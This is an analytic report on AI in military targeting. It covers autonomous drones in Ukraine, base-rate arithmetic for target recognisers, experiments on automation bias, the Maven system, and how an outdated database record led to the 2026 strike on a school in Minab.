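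Russia has come closest to complete autonomy with the V2U, a drone it keeps revising. Bondar and Mande describe the V2U as fully autonomous and later write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody has fielded complete autonomy. Bondar and Mande may mean only that the drone selects its own target while people still plan much of the mission. They give no hit rate or error rate for the V2U.

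Stronger evidence of machines choosing targets came from a different Russian drone. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on Ukrainian experts and officials who examined wreckage. The Molniyas had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for an operator's signal. The computer was unencrypted, so the experts could read the stored terrain images that the drone used to stay on course and the code listing the kinds of object it would attack.

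According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, and its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, picked the final target by itself. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks. The recognition software may therefore have worked as its developers intended, while the steering failed. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other Molniyas, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

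This drone meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon because software selected the final target and engaged it without an operator. It doesn't meet Bondar and Mande's stricter test because a person chose the destination.

Toggweiler reports in *Ukraine* that a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry with autonomous drones in a test two years before the news became public in 2026. If so, Bondar's 2025 conclusion that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield had at least one exception. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that its forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. In normal practice, however, people still decide whether to attack, Ukrainian soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă for *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions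 as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

### What happens when the recogniser chooses

Suppose a drone searches an area where 1 vehicle in 50 is hostile, and its recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time on both hostile and civilian vehicles. Out of 1,000 vehicles, 20 are hostile, and the recogniser flags 19 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 980 civilian vehicles, which is 49. Only 19 of its 68 alarms are correct, or about 28 per cent. If p is the share of vehicles that are hostile, then

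share of alarms that are correct = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)).

| Hostile vehicles among those the model examines | Correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 28% |
| 1 in 5 | 83% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 9 in 10 | 99.4% |

The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any recogniser. A model that does well on a stretch of front with no civilians can do very badly in a city, even if its accuracy on each kind of vehicle stays the same. If 1 vehicle in 50 is hostile, the model could mistake only about 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for hostile, instead of 1 in 20, for 95 per cent of its alarms to be correct.

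A target selected by a pilot is more likely to be hostile to begin with, because pilots know where the front runs, receive reports from reconnaissance drones and can watch what a vehicle is doing. Suppose that 9 in 10 of the vehicles they select are hostile. With ordinary lock-on, the software follows whatever the pilot chose, so 1 strike in 10 is on a civilian vehicle. If a recogniser must also classify the vehicle as hostile before the drone attacks, that falls to about 1 strike in 170, but 5 per cent of the correct strikes are blocked.

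That improvement assumes that the pilot and the model make unrelated mistakes, but a civilian van under a camouflage net might fool both. If the model catches only half of the pilot's mistakes, about 94 per cent of the remaining strikes are correct. The order in which the pilot and the model check targets also matters, because a person who reviews the model's alarms in the first example has to reject 49 of 68, possibly within seconds.

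A real recogniser also has a harder task than the example suggests, because a vehicle's type does not always show whether it is hostile. ZIR's model can identify a minivan, but soldiers and families both drive minivans, and it may not be possible to tell them apart from the air.

### Is choosing the target enough supervision?

People who defend lock-on point out that a person has looked at the target and decided to attack it. Bondar found that Ukrainian officers want to automate as much as possible but leave this decision to a person. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, calls the autonomous selection of targets "a moral line that should not be crossed" in *Ukranian Drones*, a feature on semi-autonomous weapons. A drone that only follows a target chosen by its pilot does not cross that line, although Asaro also worries about increasing autonomy in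 general.

A target's surroundings can change between the pilot's approval of an attack and the strike. A drone that locks on from one kilometre away and flies at 30 metres per second reaches a parked vehicle in 33 seconds. If it chases a lorry driving away at 64 kilometres per hour, it closes the gap at only about 12 metres per second and needs about 80 seconds to reach it. In that time the lorry travels about 1.5 kilometres. A lorry that was alone on a field track when the pilot approved the attack could be in a village street when the drone hits it.

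A tracking drone follows its target and explodes wherever the vehicle has gone, whereas an artillery shell, which also can't be recalled, lands roughly where the crew aimed it. The tracker is designed only to follow the vehicle, so it doesn't react if a bus pulls up alongside or medics reach the vehicle's wounded crew. If something briefly hides the target, the tracker may switch to a similar vehicle nearby.

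Ukrainian operators can override a drone's automatic functions only while their link to it works. Developers added the guidance for when the link fails. When that happens, nobody is supervising the drone, even if a human was in the loop when it locked on.

Rules could limit the damage by cancelling the lock after 20 seconds, or when the target leaves an area the pilot has drawn on a map. But a drone without GPS may be unable to determine its position precisely, and one that abandons its target still has to come down somewhere with its explosives. A second image model could look for people near the target, though it might not be able to tell bystanders from the crew. Having the pilot select a target and the drone pursue it automatically seems adequate for a dive of a few seconds at an isolated tank, but it is harder to justify when the pursuit is longer or more people might come near.

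People can also select the wrong target. A person chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), by former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos, describes another case, from Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy. Ramos authorised fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have helped, but that a person should still decide in ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians.

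Guidance software may also change who selects targets. Soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. The software replaces flying skill, but a new operator still needs to be able to tell an army lorry from a farmer's.

Both armies are under pressure to reduce the human role in selecting targets, because they are short of trained operators' time and a single FPV strike involves three to six people, by Bondar and Mande's count. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that such incentives will end human targeting completely. Removing the pilot would be a small technical step. The Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat that Ukraine's Khartia brigade uses, can already work with or without one, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже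 неможливо* (2026). The Fourth Law plans for a pilot to launch the drone and mark a point on a map, after which it would find a target, drop a bomb and return in radio silence. The pilot would then be approving a place instead of a vehicle, and the share of civilian vehicles there would again determine how many of the drone's alarms were wrong.

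## Experiments on people who receive machine advice about targets

Armed forces often leave the final decision to a person, partly because they hope that person will catch the machine's mistakes. Accidents are a poor guide to how often this happens, because cases where a crew rightly ignores bad advice are not investigated. In an experiment, researchers can give many people the same kind of advice, make some of it wrong on purpose and count how many people follow the wrong advice.

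### Ten aircraft and an adviser who may be wrong

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had only 7 or 10 seconds per picture.

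In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The instructions attributed it to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and described that adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing. Participants had no way of knowing that the experimenters had randomised whether the advice was right. Four of the eight kinds of advice were right, so if each came up equally often, even the "extensively tested" adviser was right only half the time.

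Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The predicted chance of switching to follow an algorithm was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people with more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners distrust algorithms, that people with a little knowledge are overconfident in them, and that experts rely on them about as much as they should.

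This reading is inconsistent because it treats a switching rate of 20 per cent as aversion at one end of the scale and a lower rate, 16 per cent, as good judgement at the other. A switch is a mistake only if the advice was wrong. Participants who had done badly during practice provide better evidence. Among their switches that changed whether the answer was correct, the share that corrected an error rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent with greater knowledge of AI.

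Many participants were also bad at the task. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, hardly better than guessing between "friendly" and "enemy". Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, and has good reason to take it if the adviser is described as well tested. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer on an algorithm's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent of the time for those with a perfect score.

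### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer, lower figures in the study's text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
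| The same, adviser described as extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| The same, adviser described as still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Kept their answer after right AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

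The study gives two sets of switching rates. Those in its summary tables cover every round in which people received advice, while those in the text are about half as high, and the study doesn't explain what they count. Cadets switched much less often than the public on either measure. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, which made almost no difference to the public.

Whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm made little difference to either group. On the lower measure, cadets switched 6.5 per cent of the time when advised by an algorithm and 6.1 per cent when advised by a human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. This complicates the idea of automation bias, because people who follow a human analyst almost as readily as an algorithm may simply be too willing to take advice from either.

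When the advice was wrong, members of the public switched to it in 18.2 per cent of rounds and cadets in 8.3 per cent, according to a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. These rates are a better measure of the effect of wrong advice than rates that include rounds in which the advice was right. They probably still understate the difference between the groups, because some people had already given the wrong answer that the adviser then recommended, so the advice could not change it. If practice scores are a guide, about 52 per cent of the public's first answers were right, compared with 77 per cent of the cadets'. Wrong advice would then have overturned roughly 35 per cent of the public's right answers and 11 per cent of the cadets'.

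The figures for rejecting right advice, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, provide very little information. They seem to include everyone who kept their answer after right advice, even people who had been right from the start and had no reason to change. This reading fits the study's count of 516 rounds, since 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce about 524 rounds with advice. Since the advice was right in only about half of those rounds, the measure could hardly have risen above 50 per cent. Kahn and colleagues concede that it cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. They still conclude that participants rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, which these data cannot show.

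### Training or skill?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more careful, though they say they cannot prove it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. But in the statistical model, knowledge of AI had no detectable effect on whether someone followed wrong advice.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. However, five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may have removed only part of skill's effect.

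The groups differed in other ways. The public came from nine countries and answered in 2022, while the cadets answered three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course. They were students aged about 22 taking a 12-minute survey in which mistakes harmed no one. Serving officers might do better because of their experience, or worse because they are tired and under fire.

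Participants in both experiments also had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that people rely on a system more when they see its recommendation before forming a view, and that forming a view first can make their decisions more accurate. An officer who receives a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first, so the West Point result may be too optimistic for such systems. That experiment also couldn't test whether people miss a threat that the system fails to flag, or whether they fail to look at a correct display, as happened on the USS Vincennes.

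### Soldiers who trusted the machine less

A more realistic experiment points towards distrust of machine advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a decision-support system used for targeting. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky's essay on the results, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was larger when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

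This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes, but weaker evidence that they judge its proposals well. The comparison measures which source participants trusted more, and a soldier could prefer a human officer's report while still approving too many of the machine's proposals. Similarly, an explanation that makes people more willing to approve a strike is an improvement only if the strike is justified.

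Soldiers may not behave this way at work. A commenter on Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, wondered whether participants were more careful because researchers were studying them, and pointed to reports from Gaza that operators approved some suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected combatants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, testing individual operators for bias would miss the problem, because even a careful operator can be following a rule that was badly set.

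### Shoot or don't shoot

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested machine advice in simulated decisions to kill. In 2024, they had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy play a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying an object such as a rifle or a camera. The trainees could click a mouse to shoot, but their orders allowed this only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those that image-recognition software adds, and some labels were wrong.

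The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted what they saw over the labels, perhaps because the briefing had warned them that the labels could be wrong.

The trainees' own visual judgement was not very reliable. In one set of clips, they made far fewer correct decisions when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, the chance of a correct decision in the sharper footage fell from about 93 per cent with the rifle to about 29 per cent with the camera, which would mean that most trainees shot the person with the camera. Accurate labels could therefore have prevented many errors, but they had no detectable effect. With only 81 participants, however, the experiment could have missed a change of up to about ten percentage points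 in those clips.

The three military samples give little support to the fear that soldiers will obey the machine. Cadets followed wrong advice less than the public did, Israeli personnel preferred human sources, and Australian trainees apparently ignored the labels. Research outside the armed forces suggests one reason. Ziadeh and Knoche compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts working outside their normal jobs. Where experts did their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Identifying aircraft on a screen is not a cadet's job, so cadets might do better still on a task they knew. But Ziadeh and Knoche also warn that tiring visual work can lead people to look only at what the software has highlighted, and reviewing hours of drone footage is that kind of work.

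### Are two heads better than one?

Resisting bad advice is only useful if the person also accepts good advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores.

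People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of these experiments show the difference. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both. People were right 55 per cent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews and 81 per cent at identifying birds. If their errors were unrelated to the machine's, 100 cases would divide up like this:

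| Out of 100 cases | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, person right | 40 | 59 |
| Advice right, person wrong | 33 | 14 |
| Advice wrong, person right | 15 | 22 |
| Advice wrong, person wrong | 12 | 5 |
| **Right with person and AI together (measured)** | **69** | **90** |

The person's judgement matters in the two middle rows, where either the person or the machine is right, but not both. For hotel reviews there are 48 such cases, and people must have chosen correctly in about 29 of them to reach a total of 69. Always accepting the advice would have been correct in 33 of the 48. For birds, people chose correctly in about 31 of 36 such cases.

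The same arithmetic gives the condition for a supervisor to improve on the machine alone:

c × (cases where only the person is right) > r × (cases where only the machine is right).

Here c is the share of the machine's errors that the person corrects, counting only errors where the person knows better, and r is the share of the machine's correct answers that the person overrules. Automation bias lowers c, and algorithm aversion raises r. Even a person with neither bias adds nothing if they are never right when the machine is wrong.

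Those cases arise when the person has information or skill that the machine lacks. An officer who knows that a friendly squadron is due back can correct a system that has only a radar track, but will seldom judge an image better than a model that has the same image and more time to study it. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a similar result from a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models did better than either alone because they made different errors.

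Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations, a popular remedy, nor showing how confident the AI was had a significant effect on the combined performance. This is consistent with the Israeli experiment, though it may not seem so, because more information can change how much people trust a system without making them better at telling when it is wrong.

The meta-analysis does not justify removing the supervisor whenever a model scores higher in tests. Researchers can tell whether the person or the model performs better because they measure both on the same cases. An armed force has to decide beforehand which to rely on, and a model that did better in peacetime may do worse against a new kind of camouflage. A supervisor who slightly reduces accuracy on familiar targets may still be worth keeping if he or she can recognise unfamiliar ones. The experiments also varied widely, and few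 divided the work so that people and machines each did what they did better.

### Battle plans from people and machines

The US Air Force has compared people and software at planning in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). According to the Pentagon, programs from two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour in the second trial, with accuracy "on par with human performance". In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* cites a general's estimate that the software was about 400 times faster than people, though not all of its plans were viable.

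Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in the third trial, 97 per cent of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. People took about 19 minutes, and an officer in charge said the software was up to 90 per cent faster. The officer also said the team saw no hallucinations (invented information).

The 97 per cent is the best program's score, so it overstates how well the programs did as a group. The speeds are also hard to compare. A program 90 per cent faster than a person would need about two minutes for a 19-minute task, and one 400 times faster about three seconds. The figures come from different trials and may measure different things. Even so, the best program was so far ahead that people who rewrote its plans would probably make many of them worse.

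Checking a plan is a different skill from writing one. An officer might notice that a plan sends a refuelling aircraft within range of enemy missiles, even without being able to write a better plan in 19 minutes. The published success rates cover human and machine plans separately, so they do not measure how many of the machine's bad plans an officer would have caught.

How thoroughly people can check targets proposed by a machine depends partly on time. Shereshevsky imagines a system that proposes 50 targets a day, whereas a traditional process might have found 100 in a year. One reviewer working an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each target, which may be enough to read a file but not to send a drone for another look. Adding reviewers would help, but the approval of targets in the war against Iran showed how strongly commanders value speed.

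The numbers are larger still for plans. More than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours per problem, so in practice the software would also have to choose which few the officer sees.

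## The Maven targeting system and the strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile destroyed a primary school in Minab, Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to choose targets in that campaign, and officers were supposed to review every target before a strike. But US military records still listed the school as a naval facility.

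### From sensor data to a strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to sort drone footage with image-recognition software. Palantir, the American data company, has since turned it into a much larger system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven was used in the war, drawing partly on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems, but with Maven they can find a target, choose how to attack it and start the attack from one screen.

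| Step | What does the work |
|---|---|
| Collecting radar signals, images and intercepted communications | Conventional software |
| Finding vehicles and other objects in the images | Learned vision models |
| Looking up what a known site is | Databases that people fill in, largely by hand |
| Showing everything on one map | Conventional software |
| Listing targets by type and ranking them | Maven with Claude, a language model |
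| Proposing a unit, a weapon and a direction of attack | Maven, by methods that are not public |
| Choosing and approving the strike | People |
| Reading damage reports and drawing up a new list | Maven with Claude |

Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, has been part of Maven since late 2024. A commander can, for example, ask for every radar station or missile battery and get a list ranked by strategic importance. Published accounts rarely specify which component does which job, so parts of the table are inferences.

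Maven's vision models recognised objects with roughly 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data quoted by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, the models' accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newer models are probably better, but that might not have helped in Minab, because the military gets its official description of a building from a database.

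The main intelligence database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and analysts still enter much of its content by hand. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that an automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

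### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, had matched the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had about 2,000 people.

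The comparison is about how efficiently a staff can process targets. It doesn't show that 20 people can check as many old records as 2,000 could. The corps developed this way of working largely through exercises, where the organisers usually know what each target is, so nobody has to find out whether a building has changed hands. Probasco also described the corps' goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people divided those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

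### How the school remained a military target

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school's separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. Google Earth images show an outdoor play area by 2017.

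In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, then used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to work out the strike's coordinates, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

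The New York Times also reported that the imagery was seven years old. Its age does not fully explain the error, because a photograph from 2019 should already have shown the fence, the entrances and the play area, which were all visible from above by 2017. Either the staff relied on even older pictures of this building, or they had an adequate picture and trusted the label.

Target vetting might also have caught the mistake. In this step, analysts test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but American doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it carried out this vetting.

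### The morning of the strike

Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the events from interviews, video and satellite images. The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father picked up his 10-year-old son and drove to a supermarket, and ten minutes later he heard the explosions.

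The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. Nobody outside the US military has established how many weapons struck the school, and estimates of the death toll vary.

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, cited by Associated Press in July | 157 to 168 |
| Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) | At least 165 |
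| Iranian state media, soon after the strike | 168 |
| Iranian authorities, cited by Human Rights Watch in March | At least 175 |
| Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) | About 180 |

Airwars has the best-documented figure because it identified 157 of the dead by name. They were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school.

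The evidence that American forces were responsible is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring naval base the same day, and the legal website Just Security points out that no other country in the war is known to operate Tomahawks. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible. President Donald Trump said in June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States had done it.

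### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon assigned the full inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. According to KEYT, members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end".

In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff the report would be withheld until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) relayed the story. There was still no sign of a release in early December. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility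 and describe what had happened.

Without the report, the public account comes mostly from anonymous officials. They agree about the outdated record, and one of CNN's sources said the military knew within days how the mistake had happened. The officials have said much less about how the building got from the database onto the day's list of targets.

### What is known about the part AI played

American forces used Maven with Claude in the wider campaign, but officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error in Minab. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) cites the newspaper's reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered functions.

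Klare, by contrast, writes that Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But Klare also calls AI's role in the strike unclear, and the other reports of the inquiry don't mention such a list. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company did not know how the military had used its models, but he thought the principle that a person makes the final decision had been followed. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that he can't know this without knowing how the models were used. Even if Amodei is right, the person who approved the strike could have had incorrect information, since the principle only requires that a person approve it.

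### A failure of records and staffing

On one reading, AI was incidental. The wrong entry was more than ten years old, and the analyst's note predates Claude. Staff using the same database and paper maps could have made the same mistake.

NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which involved no learned system, supports this reading. American planners were aiming at a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong address for it. The databases they used to check the target still showed the embassy at its old location, so the checks did not catch the error. The bombing killed three Chinese journalists.

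People who blame staffing point to recent cuts. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce harm to civilians, which included mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Hegseth also shrank the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff had been updating the military's no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told Associated Press that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date.

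The outdated records existed before the cuts, but the cuts stopped some of the people who were correcting them. The shortage of specialists also predates the cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that he could barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017. In his view, the profession had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, when the military seldom needed long lists of buildings in another country.

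### A failure that speed made harder to catch

On the other reading, the record was wrong, but the question is why nobody noticed. A wrong entry does no harm until someone uses it, and faster targeting means that more entries are used. If one in every 1,000 sites on a target list were really a school or a clinic, a campaign against 100 targets would have about a 90 per cent chance of hitting none. The American campaign struck more than 13,000 targets in its first 38 days, by the White House's count. At that error rate, it would have hit about 13 schools or clinics.

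Speed may also weaken the review. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that armed forces designed their oversight for decisions made at human speed, and should redesign it before they fully integrate AI systems that find targets faster.

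Minab is an awkward example for this argument because the strike came on the first day. Planners had more time to prepare those targets than any they chose later, when Maven was turning damage reports into new target lists within minutes. According to The New Arab's summary of CNN's reporting, analysts could not update all the information before the attack began. That suggests there were too many targets for the staff, but not that AI was the reason.

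The published evidence supports the first reading as an explanation of where the error came from. The second may explain why nobody caught it, but that would require evidence that Maven lengthened the first day's target list or shortened the review, and nobody has published any.

### How long can a reviewer look?

Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The time available to review each one is

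number of reviewers × 86,400 seconds / number of targets.

| Reviewers working at once | 1,000 targets in a day | 342 targets a day, the average over 38 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 2,000 | 48 hours | 140 hours |

The numbers of reviewers in the table are illustrative because the military has not disclosed how many people checked the targets. The table assumes that each reviewer works around the clock. If 20 people instead split the day into three equal shifts, each target gets under ten minutes of review.

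Preparation before the war would have allowed far more time per target. If the same 20 people had worked eight hours a day for 30 days on the first 1,000 targets, they would have had almost five hours for each. The 86-second figure is therefore a poor estimate of the time someone spent on the school. It is more relevant to targets that appear during a campaign and need a decision the same day.

A basic check of the school might have taken very little time. Within a week of the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) had examined about 40 publicly available satellite images of the area, covering 25 years. Its researchers knew which building to look at, whereas the military would have had to check every target. But if comparing one site with a recent image takes five minutes, 11 people could check 1,000 sites in one eight-hour shift, for a total of about 83 hours of work.

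The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Marta Bo, who studies the law of military technology at the Asser Institute, argues that the mistake was preventable and that a gross failure to verify a target can serve as evidence of recklessness or intent in a war-crimes case.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known allegation of hurried review concerns Israel's Lavender system. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender as a learned system that scored people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known members of armed groups. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

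One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 in 26 eight-hour shifts. The officers also said the army had checked a sample by hand and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked. Checking for a man's voice would reveal a phone that now belonged to a woman, but not one that had passed to a militant's brother.

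The Israeli military disputed this account. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed combatants, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports of such quick decisions.

Both accounts could be partly accurate. An officer might have spent 20 seconds on Lavender's output for someone other analysts had already investigated, or practice might have varied between units and over time. Without records of individual decisions, outsiders can't tell how common the 20-second review was.

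Lavender's alleged errors also differed in kind from the one in Minab. Lavender inferred from patterns in data that someone was a combatant, and a reviewer with time and other evidence could catch a wrong inference. In Minab the error was already in the military's official record, so a reviewer could have studied that record for an hour and still approved the strike.

### Why more approvals don't fix a shared error

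Suppose that each reviewer catches 80 per cent of wrong targets and that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. One reviewer then misses 20 per cent of the wrong targets, and three reviewers in a row miss only 0.8 per cent. But suppose that some wrong targets come from a false record that all the reviewers rely on, so that none of them can catch the error. If s is the share of wrong targets with this cause, c is the chance that a reviewer catches any other error, and k is the number of reviewers, then

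share of wrong targets missed = s + (1 − s)(1 − c)^k.

When s is one half, a single reviewer misses 60 per cent of errors, three reviewers miss 50.4 per cent, and ten miss almost exactly 50 per cent. Adding reviewers removes nearly all the errors that people can see but doesn't reduce the half that they can't.

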